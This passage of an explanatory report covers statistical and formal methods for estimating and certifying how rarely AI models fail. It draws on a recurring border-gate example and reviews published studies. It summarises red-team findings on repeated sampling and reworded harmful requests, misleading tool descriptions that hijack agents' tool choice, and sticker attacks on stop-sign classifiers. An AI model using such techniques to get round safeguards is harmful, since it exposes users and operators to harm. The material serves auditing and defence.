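or about 63%. Ordinary use adds up in the same way. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so an answer with a probability of one in a million would appear about 2,500 times a day. Counting failed attempts is impractical for limits that low, so researchers have developed ways to estimate such rates from far fewer attempts.

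### When attempts add up

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another model judged the answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of the requests as having produced harm.

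The 63% figure also assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose 1 in 100 wordings of a request works 1% of the time and the rest never work, so the average success rate is 1 in 10,000. An attacker who sends a new random wording each time still has a 63% chance of succeeding within 10,000 attempts. An attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it 10,000 times has only a 1% chance, because that wording probably never works. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating a failed attempt will always fail. Attackers who learn from their failures and drop useless wordings can do better than the formula predicts.

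Differences between wordings can be much larger than in this example. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The smaller figure should not be taken literally, but a low rate for one wording is poor evidence of a low rate for another.

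### Multi-level splitting

Multi-level splitting breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events. Suppose the border gate's supplier lends the testers a copy of its software so they can try simulated disguises on a computer. The gate opens at a similarity score of 0.80, and none of 10,000 random disguises scores close to that.

The testers look at the best tenth, which all score above 0.35, and discard the rest. They copy the survivors until they have 10,000 disguises again, then make many small random changes to each copy, undoing any change that takes the score below 0.35. The result is a varied set of disguises that all score above 0.35. The best tenth of these score above 0.48, and the testers repeat the procedure from there. After five such rounds, 40% of the disguises in the final set open the gate. The estimated chance that a random disguise opens it is

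0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 × 10⁻⁶

or 1 in 250,000. In general, if s is the score and L₁, L₂, …, L_K are the rising levels, with L_K the level at which the system fails,

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_K₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor is large enough to measure with a moderate sample.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that, of 500 properties the network should satisfy, it violated 172 for at least one input. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest violations, even with ten billion samples per property. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes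 for plain sampling.

Each small change requires another run of the model. Webb and colleagues made 1,000 changes to each of 10,000 copies, which is ten million runs per round. At that rate, the five rounds in the gate example would take 50 million runs, and 50 million random disguises would open the gate about 200 times anyway. Splitting becomes worthwhile for rarer failures. If the example took six more rounds, giving an estimate of 4 × 10⁻¹², splitting would need roughly twice as many runs, while plain sampling would need a million times as many disguises.

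The method assumes that the score rises on the way to a failure and that the small changes explore the remaining disguises thoroughly. For example, a printed pattern might not affect the score until it is almost complete. The testers would then discard half-finished patterns in the first round, and the final estimate could be far too low.

A more basic limitation is that the method estimates only how often random inputs cause a failure. Webb and colleagues warn that it may not be appropriate against an effective adversary, because the inputs that cause failure may be so rare that the search stops before reaching them.

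Liu and colleagues adapted splitting to language models. They pause many partly written answers, group them by signs of how they are likely to end, and give each group a similar number of continuations. They weight each answer so that groups with extra continuations don't count for too much. On average the estimate is correct however the answers are grouped, but a single run can be far off. In one test, the probability of a toxic story was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. With random grouping, 91% of runs estimated zero, and a few large overestimates made up for them. An auditor who ran that version once would probably conclude that toxic stories never occur.

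Better grouping reduced this problem. One version's average over 40 runs was within 1% of the reference rate, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.07 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the rate. By the measure Liu and colleagues use, this version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. The reference rate isn't very precise either, since it corresponds to 13 toxic stories in about a million.

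### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Testers can also measure the success rates of a few hundred queries and extrapolate to the worst among many thousands. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and examine how rare high scores are. For many kinds of data, extreme-value theory predicts that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line once ψ is high enough:

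log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. They then convert ψ back into a probability.

As a simplified example with two points, suppose the best query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the best in 1,000 has 10⁻³. Using ten times as many queries has reduced the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The line through these points predicts that each further factor of ten will reduce it by a quarter again, so the best query in 10,000 should reach 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, and the best in 100,000 about 2%.

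To test this, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For four Anthropic models, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce harmful output. In most of these tests, they measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than judging thousands of complete answers.

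The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by 2.4. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Larger samples reduced the average error, which was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude with 1,000 queries.

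They also forecast the chance of at least one success when each of n queries gets one answer, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the 63% calculation with a different rate for each query. The forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller test, they counted a jailbreak if any part of an answer contained a keyword for the dangerous information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

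These estimates assume that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, and they gave no margin of error for their forecasts. Angell and colleagues reported accurate predictions for unseen queries, but their test was fairly easy. They randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to making the forecast and 70% to checking it, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups.

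### Sampling from a less safe model

If a model rarely gives harmful answers, testers can sample from an altered version that gives them often, and then correct for the alteration. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the real one to write a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/1,000. For k answers x₁ to x_k, the estimate is

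(1/k) × sum over i of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, p is the real model's probability of writing the answer, and q is the altered model's. Angell and colleagues made models less safe by adjusting the models' internal activity during writing. They matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers.

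Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, altered the model's parameters instead, and estimated rates as low as 10⁻⁹. They chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, so they could measure the errors in their estimates. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on a small model, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged over the events. Each estimate used 128 samples, after a separate training stage.

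Importance sampling fails if the altered model seldom writes a kind of harmful answer that the real model does write. The testers then probably never see such an answer, and their estimate is too low. Repeated runs may still give consistent estimates, because they all miss the same answers.

### Rigorous lower bounds

The guided search by Nazeri and colleagues avoids this problem because it gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm. A language model writes an answer as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. All possible answers to a prompt therefore form a tree, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. If three tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05 lead to a harmful answer, that branch has a probability of 0.0001. If the search finds another harmful branch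 with a probability of 0.00003, the total probability of a harmful answer is at least 0.00013, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

The search explores likely branches where the model's internal activity resembles its activity during harmful answers. When it reaches text that the judge classifies as harmful, it adds the branch's probability to the total and stops exploring that branch, because every continuation of a harmful text counts as harmful. If this resemblance is a poor guide to harm, the search is less efficient but the bound is still valid.

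Nazeri and colleagues tried this on four prompts with ten combinations of sampling settings each. They allowed each method 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling found no harmful answers in any of the forty cases, so its lower bound was always zero.

| Model and subject of the prompt | Upper bound from plain sampling | Lower bound from guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, making an explosive | 25% to 28% | 0 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
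| Llama 3.2 3B, making an explosive | 4% to 5% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, breaking into Wi-Fi | 9% | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, robbing a bank | 9% to 12% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The gap between the bounds is very wide. The upper bounds are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for very few answers, only about a dozen for Phi-4, and the guided search does not lower the upper bounds. The lower bounds prove that harmful answers are possible, at least by the judge's criterion. In the first three experiments, that criterion was whether the answer contained any term from a short list. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that the model in one experiment cannot be certified as safe, which follows only if the certificate requires a rate of zero. For example, a lower bound of one in a million is compatible with a limit of one in 100,000.

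### Residual risk and the rate of discovery

Software testers often use fuzzing, in which one program generates huge numbers of inputs for another and watches for errors. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares this to surveying insects in a rainforest. If ecologists keep catching species they have never seen before, many more must remain undiscovered. In fuzzing, a species can be a path an input takes through the tested program's code.

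The Good-Turing estimator puts the chance that the next input takes a new path at approximately n₁/N, where N is the number of inputs tried and n₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken. If a million inputs have produced 50 such paths, the estimate is 50/1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. The first input to trigger an error would also take a new path, so when no error has occurred, the chance that the next input causes one should be no higher than this estimate. Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* describes the resulting stopping rule, which ends the campaign once the estimated chance of finding a new path falls below a chosen threshold.

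The estimate depends on how finely the testers categorize the responses. If they record only "refused" or "harmful" and a language model refuses all 600 requests, no category has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero. The rule of three would still give an upper bound of 0.5%. Testers would have to distinguish many kinds of refusal or partial compliance before they could use new kinds of response as evidence of risk.

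The estimator also assumes that the testers draw every input independently and in the same way. A tester who adapts violates this assumption. Suppose someone tries 500 variations of a paper mask at the gate and stops seeing new reactions from the software, so the estimated chance of a discovery becomes very low. The tester then switches to silicone and sees five new reactions in ten visits. The estimate applied only to further visits with paper masks.

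Many fuzzers adapt too, by making new inputs from old ones that reached new code. Böhme ran one such fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the bias shrank as the campaigns went on. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests borrowing corrections from ecologists, who also concentrate on places where they have already found something. One correction gives less weight to finds that the search was especially likely to make. Testers have an advantage over ecologists because they can measure the bias during the campaign, by comparing each prediction with what the fuzzer finds next.

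*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the idea to AI failures and calculates an upper confidence bound on the chance that a session contains a kind of failure not seen before. The bound remains valid no matter when the testers stop, which removes the supplier's incentive to end the test when the results look good.

### Which results can support "unlikely"

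| Method | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-level splitting | Point estimate | The search can reach all the important kinds of failure |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Point estimate for the worst query | Later queries come from the same source, and the trend continues |
| Importance sampling | Point estimate | The altered model produces all the important kinds of failure |
| Guided tree search | Lower bound | The judge recognises harm correctly |
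| Good-Turing estimator | Estimate of an upper limit | Testers draw inputs independently and in the same way |

To support a claim that success is unlikely, an auditor needs an upper bound on the success rate. A lower bound can refute the claim if it exceeds the agreed limit, but a very small one is not evidence of safety, because a poor search also produces a small lower bound. The discovery rate comes closest to the upper bound the auditor needs, if it has a proper confidence bound and the testers didn't adapt.

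Point estimates can help if the auditor knows how wrong they tend to be. The auditor can measure this by running the method on positive controls, which are failures in the same model whose rates are known. If 95% of those estimates are within a factor of 16, an estimate of 10⁻⁸ for the real failure suggests a rate below about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, so a limit of one in a million leaves some room for error. This evidence is much weaker than a confidence bound, because the real failure may be harder to find than the controls.

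Whether a method overestimates or underestimates also matters. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared four methods on small models for rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Two methods that search through input text often returned zero for the rarest events. A third usually overestimated the rate, while their own version of splitting was closer on average but sometimes far too low. They suggest that the method that usually overestimates may be preferable for audits of catastrophic risks. Its results still should not be treated as upper bounds, because it may not overestimate on other systems.

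For the border gate, whose limit is 1 in 1,000, the auditor can count how many visits with the best disguise succeed. For a limit of 1 in a million, the auditor could use splitting or importance sampling to estimate the success rate of one specified attack. The auditor would then report the result as an estimate, along with the errors on the positive controls. Neither method rules out a different attack that succeeds more often.

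## What can a mathematical proof guarantee?

A mathematical proof can rule out every attack in a defined set, including attacks that nobody has thought of. For example, it can show that a classifier gives the same label to every version of a photograph in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than 8 steps. Researchers call such a proof a robustness certificate.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of what testing can miss. They attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, running 200 steps of a standard gradient attack from each of ten random starting points. The network still recognised the strongest altered image the attack found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same set of allowed changes then found a version that the network read as a two.

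### Interval bounds by hand

Testing runs a model on one input at a time, while interval bound propagation runs it on a whole range of inputs at once by tracking the lowest and highest value that each quantity inside the model can take.

Consider a toy version of the border gate's software with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three neurons, units that each compute a weighted sum. The first two neurons also replace any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

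a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

s = 3 + a − b

The gate opens if the score s is above 2. An impostor's photograph has x₁ = x₂ = 1, which gives a = 0, b = 2 and s = 1, so the gate stays shut. Now let the attacker change each input by up to 0.2, so that both lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Then x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, which puts a between 0 and 0.4. The sum x₁ + x₂, and therefore b, lies between 1.6 and 2.4. The score is highest when a is as large and b as small as possible:

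s ≤ 3 + 0.4 − 1.6 = 1.8

This is below 2, so no permitted change opens the gate. Three lines of arithmetic have covered infinitely many inputs.

In a large network, the same calculation proceeds layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, and the layer multiplies them by a table of weights W and adds constants c, its results have midpoints Wμ + c and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

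The bounds can be too loose to prove a true claim. If the attacker may change each input by 0.3, the same steps give s ≤ 3 + 0.6 − 1.4 = 2.2, which proves nothing, although no attack exists. The attacker needs x₁ = 1.3 to make a equal 0.6 and x₁ = 0.7 to make b equal 1.4. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for x₁ having only one value at a time.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a remedy called a zonotope, which expresses every quantity in terms of the original changes so that shared terms can cancel. In this example, the zonotope lowers the bound from 2.2 to 1.9, which is enough for a proof.

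Developers can also train a network so that simple bounds work well on it. Gowal and colleagues added the interval bounds to the quantity that training minimises. They then certified 32% of CIFAR-10 test photographs against changes of up to 8 steps in each pixel value.

### Complete verification

A complete verifier always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, if it has enough time. It does this by splitting the problem wherever a neuron could be either zero or positive. With changes of up to 0.3, b is always positive, but a has two cases:

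- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then a = x₁ − x₂ and s = 3 − 2x₂, which is at most 1.6.
- If x₁ < x₂, then a = 0 and s = 3 − x₁ − x₂, which is also less than 1.6.

The true maximum is 1.6, so the gate stays shut. If the attacker may change each input by 0.6, the verifier finds a counterexample, such as x₁ = x₂ = 0.4, which gives a score of 2.2.

Each uncertain neuron can double the number of cases, so n of them produce up to 2ⁿ. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. They verified 45 experimental networks that tell an unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, so splitting on all of them would produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Their method splits on a neuron only when it has to, and can often ignore most of the neurons.

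They also proved properties broader than stability around a single input. One was that a network always reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict if the intruder is far enough away. A proof like this covers a whole region of the operating conditions, but somebody must be able to write the property as a formula. That is easy for distances and speeds but very hard for "this is not the person in the passport photo".

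### Results of the 2026 competition

Researchers compare verification software at an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second. Its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8.

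The winner's results varied a lot between sets of problems:

| Problem set | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Networks trained to be easy to certify | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The software has become much better at solving the collision-avoidance problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

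Network size is still a serious obstacle. The transformers in the table have the same type of architecture as modern language models but fewer than 80,000 parameters, and each pixel value may change by only one step. The tools did prove all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those properties allow changes to only a single pixel. The percentages also depend on how the organisers and contributors chose the problems. For several sets, they removed the photographs that a simple method could already certify.

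The networks in the fourth row come from a larger study that tested six networks on 10,000 photographs each. The best one for changes of 8 steps labelled 57% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. It had certificates for 35%, only slightly more than the 32% that Gowal and colleagues achieved eight years earlier. For changes of 2 steps, the best network had certificates for 66%.

### Randomized smoothing

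Verification software has to analyse the inside of a network, and large networks are too complicated for it. Randomized smoothing avoids this analysis. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the ordinary model on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input can't alter the vote much, because the noisy copies of the altered input look much like those of the original.

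Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 exactly how much protection this gives. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the share of votes for the winning label and p_B the share for the runner-up, both measured over all possible noise. The winning label cannot change as long as the size of the alteration is below

R = σ/2 × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

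Suppose σ is 0.5, at least 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph get the label "cat", and at most 5% get "dog". Then

R = 0.25 × [1.28 − (−1.64)] = 0.73

The proof assumes the worst model that could produce these votes. For a change of size d, that model's share for "cat" falls to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5) and its share for "dog" rises to Φ(−1.64 + d/0.5). At d = 0.5 the shares are 61% and 26%, so "cat" still wins. The shares become equal, at 43%, when d reaches 0.73, so no attack of any kind can stop "cat" from winning with a change smaller than that.

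Nobody can measure p_A and p_B exactly, so developers calculate confidence bounds from a sample of votes, using the same Clopper-Pearson method that auditors use for attack trials. The size of the sample limits the radius. If 1,000 copies all vote "cat", p_A is at least 99.7% at 95% confidence, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.37. If 100,000 copies all voted "cat", the radius would rise only to about 2.01.

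Sampling is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), the 2019 method used up to 100,000 noisy copies per photograph, and certifying 50,000 photographs took more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes each. The guarantee applies only to the system that votes, so if a supplier certifies that version but installs the ordinary, faster model, the guarantee does not cover the installed model.

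*LipNeXt* (2026) raises another objection, that a method is unsuitable where security guarantees must be absolute if it wrongly certifies even fewer than 0.1% of cases. If attacks need only be improbable, that error rate may be acceptable, provided the auditor reports it. LipNeXt avoids sampling by limiting how quickly the model's scores can change as the input changes, and has been applied to models with billions of parameters. If the winning score leads by 2 and the lead can't shrink by more than 4 per unit of input change, the label stays the same for any change smaller than 0.5. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) objects that such limits reduce transformers' accuracy too much and certify only very small distances.

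*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the highest recent figures, with certificates for 86% of CIFAR-10 photographs at a radius of 0.5 and 81% at a radius of 3. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 70% and 29%. These radii measure the sum of all pixel changes, so they aren't comparable with Cohen's. The method also replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a simplified, locally linear version of the model. An auditor would need to know that the certificates allow for the error in this simplification before relying on them as proofs.

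Auditors should check the unit of every certified radius. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8 steps produces a Euclidean change of 1.74. The radius of 0.73 in the example covers only 3 steps per value. On a photograph with 150,528 values, a common size for image classifiers, it covers less than one step per value. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares a Euclidean certificate with attacks that limit the change to each value, and correctly notes that the certificate does not cover all such attacks.

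### Guarantees against a named attack

Some methods with "certification" in their names give a much narrower guarantee. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests a classifier against one particular attack. The attacker can choose any combination of settings, such as the number of search steps, from a fixed list. The risk for each combination is the probability that the model classifies a random input correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. A model passes if the statistical test shows that even the worst combination has a risk below a limit α. The probability of passing a model whose worst-case risk is above α must be no more than ζ.

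Suppose α is 10% and ζ is 5%. For each combination of settings, the testers calculate a p-value, the highest probability of seeing so few successful attacks if the true risk were above 10%. If three combinations have p-values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.08, the model fails, because the largest is above ζ (0.05). Feng and colleagues also use a search algorithm to avoid trying every combination.

This is better than testing an attack only with its default settings, but the guarantee covers only that attack. A model could be certified at 10% against one gradient attack while another succeeds nearly every time. The 2018 defences that hid their gradients might well have received such a certificate despite being vulnerable to other attacks.

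*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) replaces the single attack with a probability distribution over attacks. It studies language models that choose among outside programs, called tools, by reading their descriptions. Anyone can publish a tool in an open registry, so an attacker can publish a useless one with an attractive description. In each trial, another language model writes up to five misleading tools per round for ten rounds, taking into account which tool the system chose last. The system passes the trial only if it chooses a suitable tool in all ten rounds.

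After 1,000 trials with tools that looked more official than the real ones, the 95% upper confidence bound on the pass rate was 20%. This bound certifies a weakness. An auditor would need a high lower bound on the pass rate to support a claim of safety. The result also looks worse than a figure for single choices would, because the system passes a trial only if it chooses well in all ten rounds. If the rounds were independent, a system that chose well 85% of the time would pass only 20% of trials.

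The four kinds of guarantee differ as follows:

| Method | Attacks covered | What the result applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Complete verification | Every change in the set | One input, or a defined region of inputs |
| Randomized smoothing | Every change within the radius | One input, with a stated confidence |
| Feng and colleagues | One attack with all listed settings | The average over inputs like those tested |
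| Yeon and colleagues | Attacks drawn from one distribution | The average over that distribution |

The claim about the border gate concerns the best attack the threat model permits, so the last two methods can refute it but can't establish it.

### A cap from a proof and a floor from an attack

Privacy researchers have a useful way to combine proofs with attacks. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one training record can affect the finished model. Developers typically achieve it by restricting each record's influence during training and adding random noise.

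Consider an attacker who tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Let t be the probability that they report it as present when it was, and f the probability that they report it as present when it wasn't. If the training procedure is differentially private with parameters ε and δ, then for every record and every attack

t ≤ e^ε × f + δ

Here ε measures the loss of privacy, not the size of a change to an image, and δ is a tiny allowance, such as 1 in 100,000. With ε = 1, an attacker who raises false alarms 1% of the time can detect a record that is present at most 2.7% of the time. With ε = 8, the multiplier e^ε is about 2,981, so the limit at the same false-alarm rate is far above 100% and guarantees nothing.

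The limit holds for every record, so it suits the European Data Protection Board's test, which requires an insignificant likelihood of extraction for any person. But it covers only the influence of a single record. If ten colleagues' emails mention somebody's illness, the model may reveal the illness even though no single email had much effect.

An attack gives a limit from the other side. Rearranging the formula shows that ε must be at least

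ln((t − δ) / f)

Suppose a supplier has proved that ε is 1. An auditor trains 1,000 small models with a test record and 1,000 without it, then runs the attack on all of them. The attack classifies the record as present for 100 of the first group and 10 of the second. Allowing for chance, the true-positive rate t is at least 8.2% and the false-positive rate f is at most 1.8%, so ε is at least 1.5 at 95% confidence.

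A floor can't be higher than a valid cap, so a floor of 1.5 and a cap of 1 mean that the proof or the program has an error. Perhaps the program adds less noise than the proof assumes. If the attack had produced a floor of 0.3, the true value could be anywhere between 0.3 and 1, and a better attack or a tighter proof might narrow the gap.

The same reasoning works for image classifiers, where counterexamples give a lower bound on how often an attack exists and certificates give an upper bound. Ladner and colleagues report a study of six networks in which the verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5%, so it is unknown whether an attack exists for those photographs.

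### Attacks outside the proved set

Printed spectacles can change the pixels they cover by more than 200 steps, so a certificate for changes of 8 steps wouldn't protect the gate against them. Researchers tend to use small pixel changes because they are easy to describe in a formula, not because impostors use them.

Some of the competition's problems involve more realistic changes. One set tests whether an image classifier still recognises an object in a room after the camera moves, and the best tools proved 93 of its 100 cases. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, and a traveller at the gate moves much further than that by breathing. Another set uses a second network to generate distorted digits and tests whether the classifier reads them all correctly. The best tools settled all 72 cases, but each proof covers only the distortions that the second network can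 produce.

Guarantees are even harder to prove for text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that someone who can only query a language model may have to try every text up to a given length to prove something about all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

In one of the competition's problem sets, tools therefore verify only a small classifier that reads a numerical summary of each sentence. The set's creators reworded sentences in several ways, converted every version to numbers and drew a box around the results. The best tools proved 418 boxes safe and found counterexamples in the other 662. However, a new rewording might fall outside its box, and a counterexample inside a box might not correspond to any real sentence.

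A certificate also shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. If the gate's model mistakes an impostor for their cousin, a certificate can prove that the model will keep making that mistake when the camera adds a little noise. A certified share of 66% is an average over test photographs, and an impostor can look for a passport photo among the 34% that were not certified.

### From the model to the running system

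Most of these proofs cover only the model, not the gate's camera, the software that crops the picture, the checks for masks or the threshold. A supplier may find it easier to prove that a fixed rule outside the model works, such as a lock after three failed tries.

The model in the proof may not even be the one in use. Contributors to the competition replaced the main part of an object detector with a much smaller network to suit the verification tools. Another system used several networks and a switch that chose between them, but the tools couldn't handle the switch, so the contributors trained one larger network instead. These changes are reasonable in a competition, but an auditor should insist that the certified file and the installed file be identical.

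Verification software can contain errors too. Ladner and colleagues penalised eight of the 13 tools for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, including the winner, which received one penalty. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner managed only 123. The problems' contributors had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof would have been hard to notice. ACT received ten penalties on other problem sets. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an auditor can run two independently written verifiers and also attack the certified model.

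The last gap is that most proofs assume exact numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network performs millions of such operations, and different chips may carry them out in different orders. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* cites work by Jia and Rinard showing that a network proved robust in exact arithmetic may not be robust when a computer runs it.

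The competition's organisers had the same difficulty when they checked counterexamples. They now run each counterexample with a fixed version of the software, and it overturns another tool's proof only if it violates the property with no numerical tolerance. A counterexample that falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001 still earns points but does not overturn a proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that this makes the results reproducible but does not establish what the network would do on another machine.

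Suppliers can reduce this risk by using a verifier that accounts for rounding, as PyRAT does for ordinary processors. If they know that rounding can't add more than 0.01, they can also leave a margin, for instance by proving that the toy gate's score stays below 1.99 instead of 2. In a draft standard on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC (2025) warns that adapting a network to particular hardware can affect its robustness, and recommends statistical tests after any change of arithmetic. A supplier who proves the gate's model secure on a workstation and then compresses it for a cheap chip in the gate would have to test it again, and preferably repeat the proof for the compressed version.

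## How do operating conditions lower the chance of success?

An impostor at the border gate has to fool the model through one camera, in the hall's lighting, within three tries and perhaps in front of an officer. Suppliers therefore often argue that an attack that works in the laboratory would fail in use. They may be right, but they need separate evidence for this, because some operating conditions hinder attackers much less than expected. Road signs are a good test case because researchers have argued about them since 2017 and have tried altered signs on production cars.

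### The road-sign dispute

The dispute began in July 2017 with *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). A car's camera captures a stop sign from many distances and angles, and a pattern that fools the model at one distance may be too blurred to fool it at another. Lu and colleagues argued that the car could therefore still recognise the sign by taking a majority vote over many video frames.

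Researchers altered photographs of stop signs to fool a detector, a program that finds and labels objects in an image. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. For one attack, the detector found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the unaltered ones from half a metre away. From 1.5 metres, it found 27% and 28% respectively, so the alteration made almost no difference. They also drove towards larger printed signs with a camera on the windscreen, and the detector rarely misread an altered one.

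This was weaker evidence than the title suggests. From 1.5 metres the detector missed 72% of the ordinary signs, so an attack could do little to make detection worse. Another attack, aimed at a classifier, worked better from further away. Most importantly, Lu and colleagues had not tried to make the alterations survive a change of distance. Their results showed that attacks designed for still images often fail on the road, but somebody could still design one for the road.

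In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues searched for a single printable pattern that would make a classifier misread a stop sign in many photographs taken from different distances and angles. They drove towards the altered sign from about 75 metres away, at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame of the video. A poster covering the whole sign made the classifier read "speed limit 45" in every frame, and a few black and white stickers did so in 84.8% of frames. Stickers made for a second classifier fooled it in 87.5% of frames. The first classifier read an unaltered sign correctly throughout. Eykholt and colleagues concluded that defenders should not rely on physical noise for protection.

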